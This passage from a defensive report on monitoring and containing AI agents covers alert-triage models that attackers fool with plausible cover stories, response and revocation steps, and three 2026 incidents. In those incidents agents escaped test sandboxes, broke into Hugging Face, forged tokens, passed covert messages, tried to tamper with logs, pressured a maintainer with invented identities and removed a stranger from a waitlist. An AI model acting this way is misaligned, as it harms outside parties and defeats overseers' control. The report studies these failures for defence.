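The models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks that the system had already found, so quoting only the first figure would be misleading.

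Removing the information about roles and usual hours cut the share of all attacks that Flash-Lite passed on to staff from 30% to 21%. Letting it look up further evidence with tools raised the share to 47%, but also raised false alarms from 2.7 to 18.7 a day.

Attackers can exploit the model's tendency to accept an innocent explanation. Plausible stories worked better than direct orders such as "classify as benign", which hardly ever worked. In one case, the attacker used a debugging program's file name to claim that the operations team had authorised it for an urgent fix. Canale had another model invent such stories and try again after each failure. Within eight attempts, it got Flash-Lite to dismiss 56% of the attacks that Flash-Lite had not already dismissed. Against Gemini 4, it succeeded 17% of the time, with no further successes in up to four attempts.

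A fraudster could do the same with an invoice by adding a note saying that the finance director had approved the higher amount by phone. The note contains no instruction, so a filter for prompt injection might let it through. As with approval requests, the context should therefore come from the company's own records.

Canale's full system limits what the model may dismiss. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more go straight to staff. The model can close other alerts only if it is at least 90% confident. Over three simulated periods, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and only 25 of those depended on the model's decision. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

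With these limits, the model dismissed four of 23 detected attacks in three new periods. The limits are clearly better than leaving the model unrestricted, but some detected attacks may still not reach a person. They also can't recover attacks that the earlier stages miss. The full system detected only 14 of 81 attacks of the later types.

Some companies may prefer to train a small model on their own alerts to keep the data in-house, but the results depend heavily on the training method. On alerts about unfamiliar attack types, Canale's small model wrongly closed 36% after one pass through the labelled examples and 13% after two. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to the one-pass model raised the share to between 43% and 86% across six runs. Canale suspects that his scoring favoured closing alerts too much, but his experiments didn't establish the cause.

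### What to ask about a claimed detection rate

Buyers should first ask how many false alarms the product would raise each day at their own volume of runs. They can estimate this from the false-positive rate if the harmless runs in the test resemble their own, but precision and F1 scores are useful for this only if the test had a realistic share of attacks.

The number of harmless runs limits how low a false-alarm rate a test can support. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* independent harmless runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Supporting a claim of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless runs with no false alarms, or more runs if there are any. DriftNet's 947 harmless runs would have been too few to support that claim even if it had raised no false alarms.

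| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Did the vendor fix the threshold before the test? | A threshold chosen with the correct answers makes the score look better |
| Were the runs real, and did any tasks appear in both training and testing? | A detector may learn the habits of a generator or recognise a task |
| Does it need labelled attacks, and who supplies them? | A new agent may have none |
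| How did it do on attack types left out of its design? | Scores on familiar attacks can be several times higher |
| Did attackers get to see its decisions and try again? | Fixed attacks miss what a persistent fraudster would learn |
| How many detected attacks did the alert-sorting model dismiss? | A quiet screen may mean that the model is hiding attacks |
| What counts as one detection? | One attack may cause several alerts, and some tests count an agent's mistakes as anomalies |

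A trial on the company's own records would give the best evidence. For the invoice agent, the detector could run silently for three months while the agent handles about 3,000 invoices. In a separate test copy, staff could plant hostile invoices of kinds the vendor hasn't seen, for example, with a forged delivery note, a false amount or an instruction that takes effect only after several ordinary steps.

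If the detector caught all of 30 planted attacks, its true recall on attacks like those would probably be at least 90%. That estimate wouldn't cover attacks that nobody thought to plant. The company would also need to count the time spent on false alarms as part of the price, since a cheap detector that raises 20 a day could cost more in staff time than in licence fees.

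## Containing an agent that misbehaves

An alert doesn't limit harm until a person or program acts on it, and an agent that makes 40 calls a minute can do a lot while somebody reads its log. The company therefore has to decide beforehand which responses are automatic and which wait for a person.

### Six responses to an alert

| Response | Trigger | Cost of a false alarm | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
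| Record in more detail | Any unusual signal | Storage and some reading time | A log that the agent can't change |
| Cut permissions | An alert, before anyone has looked at it | One invoice waits | A reduced grant, written and tested in advance |
| Demand fresh proof of identity | Signs of a copied credential or altered software | A few seconds, or a lockout if the check itself is faulty | A protected key and a list of approved software |
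| Pause the agent | Nobody can explain the alert by a set deadline | All invoices wait | A stop control outside the agent, and someone on duty |
| Revoke its credentials | Evidence of theft or hijacking | Hours of work to restore access | A list of every credential and sub-agent |
| Undo its work | Confirmed harmful changes | Staff redo correct drafts | A record of each change and a tested way to reverse it |

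The right response depends on the problem, so the company needn't go through the table in order. If a thief has copied the invoice agent's token, the company should revoke the token at once, because pausing the genuine agent won't stop the thief. Asking a hijacked agent to prove its identity again won't help, because it still has the right key.

Reducing an agent's permissions is the best response to automate because doing it by mistake does little harm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The invoice agent's reduced permissions could let it refer the invoice to a person and reread the invoice and order it already has open, but not open other orders or draft a payment. At a false-positive rate of 2%, this would hold up about 20 harmless invoices a month. The restriction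 should apply only to the suspicious run, or each false alarm would stop all invoice processing.

A pause is more disruptive, so a person should usually make the decision, but with a deadline. OpenAI adopted such a deadline after its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default because staff who are still unsure must pause the activity. But an agent can make 1,200 calls in 30 minutes, so the deadline works best after an automatic cut.

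The pause must also work without the agent's cooperation. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* (2026) reports that the safety researcher whose agent kept deleting her messages sent it commands to stop from her phone. The agent ignored them, and she had to run to the computer it was working on. A language model receives "stop" as text like any other input, so the company should have the policy decision point refuse every further call, which works whatever the model produces.

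Good records make all the other responses easier. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that the harness write a record whenever information moves between the agent's context, its memory and outside systems. Each record contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so editing or deleting an entry breaks the chain. The design also stores approvals and times. The paper cites a study of existing agent logs in which approvals were rare and times were missing altogether. An investigator with such a log couldn't tell how long an agent had been misbehaving.

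### Revoking everything the agent holds

Fully revoking the invoice agent's access takes several steps, because disabling its registry entry doesn't cancel the tokens already issued to it or to its purchase-order sub-agent. A service that blocks only requests from "invoice-agent" would still accept the sub-agent's requests.

1. Disable the agent's registry entry, so that no server issues it anything new.
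2. Find every sub-agent it started and disable those too.
3. Tell each service to refuse the tokens already issued, and close open connections.
4. Clear saved "allow" decisions and cancel any actions waiting in a queue.
5. Replace every key or password that the agent could have read.
6. Remove accounts, tokens and files that it created.

The second step depends on records made earlier. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want every delegation to have an expiry time and to be recorded in a chain of grants. That chain would give the company its list of sub-agents. They also recommend regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running.

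The last two steps are easy to neglect. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service for downloading software packages. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. Eight days later, agents stole the key that the rebuilt service used to sign its tokens and forged an administrator's token. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a copy of the key material that the earlier agents had left behind and forged another. Revoking individual tokens does little to stop an agent that can forge new ones. The company has to replace the signing key, which also invalidates every legitimate agent's token, so a false alarm at this level causes widespread disruption.

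In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's clean-up included removing 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabling 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

### Undoing the work

To undo the invoice agent's work, the company cancels its suspicious drafts and processes the legitimate invoices again. It should undo work back to the moment the agent read the hostile invoice, which may be well before the alert. If somebody has already released a payment, the company can't reverse it alone and has to ask the bank or the recipient.

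The company should also discard the agent's memory. Shah and Kathrotia note that deleting part of a conversation doesn't reverse a file change or an outgoing request, and that restoring the files doesn't clean the conversation. The company should also check notes saved for later runs. The model's server may keep traces too, because some servers store intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them. In one study they cite, calculations left over from an abandoned piece of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the text was gone. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case. This problem occurs only if the server keeps a session open after the work stops, so the company can avoid it by starting a new session.

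Holding an action back is usually easier than reversing it. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which software held an agent's external actions until they were checked, which reduced irreversible mistakes. The invoice agent's drafts already work this way, so they are worth keeping even if the agent becomes very reliable.

### A timed drill

The company can measure its response with a drill in the test copy of its accounting system. Suppose staff plant an invoice with a hidden instruction to look through other suppliers' orders. The invoice agent and its purchase-order sub-agent together make 40 calls a minute. The agent's narrow grant allows it to read any order.

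The last two columns show the number of calls that succeed after the first unusual one, excluding harmless rereads of the invoice and order already open.

| Time | Event | No automatic cut | Automatic cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:00 | The agent opens an unrelated supplier's order | 0 | 0 |
| 10:14:30 | The detector raises an alert | 20 | 20 |
| 10:14:33 | The automatic cut, if there is one, takes effect | 22 | 22 |
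| 10:19:30 | The person on duty opens the alert | 220 | 22 |
| 10:29:30 | After ten minutes' reading, she pauses the agent | 620 | 22 |
| 10:33:00 | The sub-agent's token expires | 690 | 22 |

The pause stopped the main agent, but the sub-agent kept making 20 calls a minute until its token ran out, which accounts for the last 70 calls. The person on duty did nothing wrong, and the company might not have discovered the gap without a drill. The company could fix it by having the policy decision point refuse every request that carries the paused run's number, whichever agent sends it.

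For a steady rate, the number of calls is

*calls* = *rate* × (*time to detect* + *time to respond*)

The automatic cut prevents 668 of the 690 calls, or about 97%, because it replaces more than 18 minutes of response time with three seconds. It prevents many more at night. If an alert arrives at 3:00 and nobody reads it until 9:00, the agents can make 14,400 calls in between.

No response can undo the 20 calls the agent made before the alert. With the narrow grant, those calls only showed the model some orders it didn't need, but with a clerk's role they could have released a payment. The automatic cut therefore reduces the damage from a long incident but doesn't make broad permissions safe.

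### Three incidents in 2026

A drill only tests attacks that someone has thought of. Three incidents disclosed between July and August 2026 show how agents behaved when nobody had anticipated the attack, although two occurred in tests with some safeguards switched off.

The largest incident began in OpenAI's tests of how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents worked in closed environments without direct internet access. They got out through the internal package service and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI says that nobody directed them to do this and that its customers' data was unaffected.

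The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of the runs. Most were part of one sustained effort, so they were not 19 separate failures. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If no run involved both models, Mythos 5 took its actions in nine of its 43 runs.

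In the third, much smaller incident, an Australian called Andrew asked an agent to book gym classes for him. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the agent removed the first person on a waiting list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. He asked it to put the person back, but it couldn't.

### Which permissions were too broad

OpenAI's agents needed the package service only to download software, but they could also write to it, and many of them shared one credential. In May they began leaving each other messages there. They could do this with the access OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. The service could also reach the internet on their behalf, so it became their way out once they found flaws in it.

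AISI gave its agents open internet access so they could download tools. It didn't tell them to leave real people alone, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

In the gym case, the booking service checked whether a customer could book or join a waiting list for a particular person, but not whether the booking they cancelled was their own. Andrew's agent couldn't undo the removal because the service correctly blocked it from adding somebody else to the list. The company with the invoice agent should look for similar one-way permissions, such as a tool that can delete a supplier's record that only an administrator can restore.

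*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) distinguishes "containment failure", in which an agent defeats security controls, from "authority failure", in which it uses its existing access for something outside its task. Bhushan puts the OpenAI incident in the first category and AISI's in the second. The distinction is useful, but the OpenAI incident fits both categories, because the messages in May required no break-in.

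The organisations' reports establish the facts above. The table gives inferences from them about what two of the controls might have changed.

| Incident | Tighter permissions (inference) | Stronger identity checks (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Download-only access would probably have prevented the first messages, but perhaps not the later break-ins, which used unknown flaws | Would have helped at first, because agents entered Hugging Face with users' credentials that were already exposed online, and sender-constrained tokens would probably have stopped that. Would have helped much less once agents could forge tokens |
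| AISI | Download-only access to a short list of sites would probably have blocked most of the 19 actions | Little help at AISI, since the agents were its own. Checks on new accounts elsewhere might have hindered the invented identities |
| Gym | An ownership check on cancellations would have prevented the removal | No help, since the request presumably came from Andrew's genuine account |

### What monitoring saw, and when

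OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff or software noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the messages and reaching the internet | The significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the research network | Responders traced it to a test, and on-call staff advised that the test needn't stop |
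| 5 July | The package service had failed, and responders found that agents controlled it | Staff revoked credentials and rebuilt the service; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | No alert in OpenAI's account | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | An alert about unusual identity-related requests | Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |

More than five and a half hours passed between the last alert and the first stops. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. If staff had received the 12:03 alert and applied the new 30-minute rule, they would have paused the tests more than two hours before the first of these actions, which is listed at 14:43 in OpenAI's timeline. This inference assumes that someone was ready to act on a Sunday and could stop every run at once. OpenAI is now building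 tools to stop all tests of a given type.

Responders to the June alert correctly identified its source, then let the test continue. A deadline for ruling out a false alarm might not have changed this, because staff may treat strange behaviour in a security test as expected. The rules also have to name behaviour that stops a run even when staff know its source. OpenAI says it is writing such triggers, including for attempts to get past a boundary and for unauthorized coordination between agents.

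OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It hadn't run these monitors on the tests in question. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

AISI responded faster but also detected the problem late. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, up to three days later, general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and is now adding some.

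In the gym case, nobody seems to have been monitoring the agent. Andrew found out because the agent told him, but self-reporting is a poor safeguard because a misbehaving agent may not disclose what it did.

Both AISI and OpenAI found that tasks the agents couldn't finish, or believed they couldn't, contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. For the invoice agent, repeated failed attempts on one invoice should therefore count as a warning sign. The agent should also have an acceptable way to give up, such as referring the invoice to a person, and the company shouldn't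 count that as a failure.

### What remains unknown

AISI can't yet establish when the agents understood that they were acting on real people, or how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise. It also can't estimate how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, because the figure of ten runs out of 122 comes from one unusual test, with open internet access and misuse filters switched off.

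Outsiders have examined part of OpenAI's account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. The missed warnings in May and June and the slow response on 19 July fall outside that period, so the public account of them appears to come mainly from OpenAI.

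The investigators also found that agents tried to tamper with logs to make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to falsify tool-use records affected the logs its graders and monitors read. OpenAI may have missed other attempts, but the result supports keeping logs where agents can't write to them.

The gym story has the weakest evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate's statement of 11 August (2026) attributed the facts to an ABC News report from the day before. The booking company declined to discuss specific security matters, so the details seem to come from Andrew and the messages he supplied. What he asked for is also disputed. According to The Next Web, the ABC reported that the agent removed the other customer before Andrew asked to move up, while a security researcher argued that his request had invited the removal. In the passage quoted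 in Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), Andrew asks and the agent replies that it had already tried, which is compatible with either order.

The incidents don't show how often an ordinary business agent would misbehave. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its usual product instructions and harness could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. This is encouraging, but it may not apply to the invoice agent if the company using it wrote its own harness.

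### Testing the controls

A company can test its controls before an incident occurs. Three measures address most of the failures in these cases.

The first is the share of permissions that an agent doesn't use:

*unused share* = 1 − *tools used* / *tools granted*

If the invoice agent had the same 12 tools as a clerk but used only three in the last 90 days, the unused share would be 75%. The owner should remove the other nine or explain why the agent needs them. The same comparison works for suppliers, folders and amounts. A low unused share doesn't prove that the policy is good. OpenAI's agents often wrote to the package service, so that permission would have counted as needed under this test. The reviewer should also ask which part of the agent's registered purpose each permission serves.

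The second measurement is the time to revoke access. The clock should start when someone gives the order and stop when the last service refuses the last credential. In the test copy, a program can make a harmless request every five seconds with each of the agent's old tokens and its sub-agents' tokens, and over any connection that was already open. In the drill, the main agent stopped at once, but the sub-agent took another three and a half minutes. The test will also expose any service that misses revocation messages and any fixed API key that nobody has changed.

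The third measure is the share of planted anomalies that staff find and deal with. OpenAI is adding tripwires, which are decoys that nothing legitimate should touch, and automatic probes that test whether its controls still work. The invoice company could create a purchase order for a supplier that doesn't exist. No legitimate invoice would match it, so alerting staff whenever an agent opens it should produce very few false alarms. A fraudster who wants only one false payment may never touch the decoy, so staff should also plant hostile invoices and copied tokens.

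An alert that nobody acts on shouldn't count as a success, as the one on 27 June shows. Suppose the company plants 20 anomalies over three months, the detector flags 18, and staff take the right action within 30 minutes on 15. The detector found 90% of the anomalies, but the company contained 75%. The company should plant some anomalies at night and at month-end, when staff are slowest to respond, and only the person running the test should know which ones are planted.
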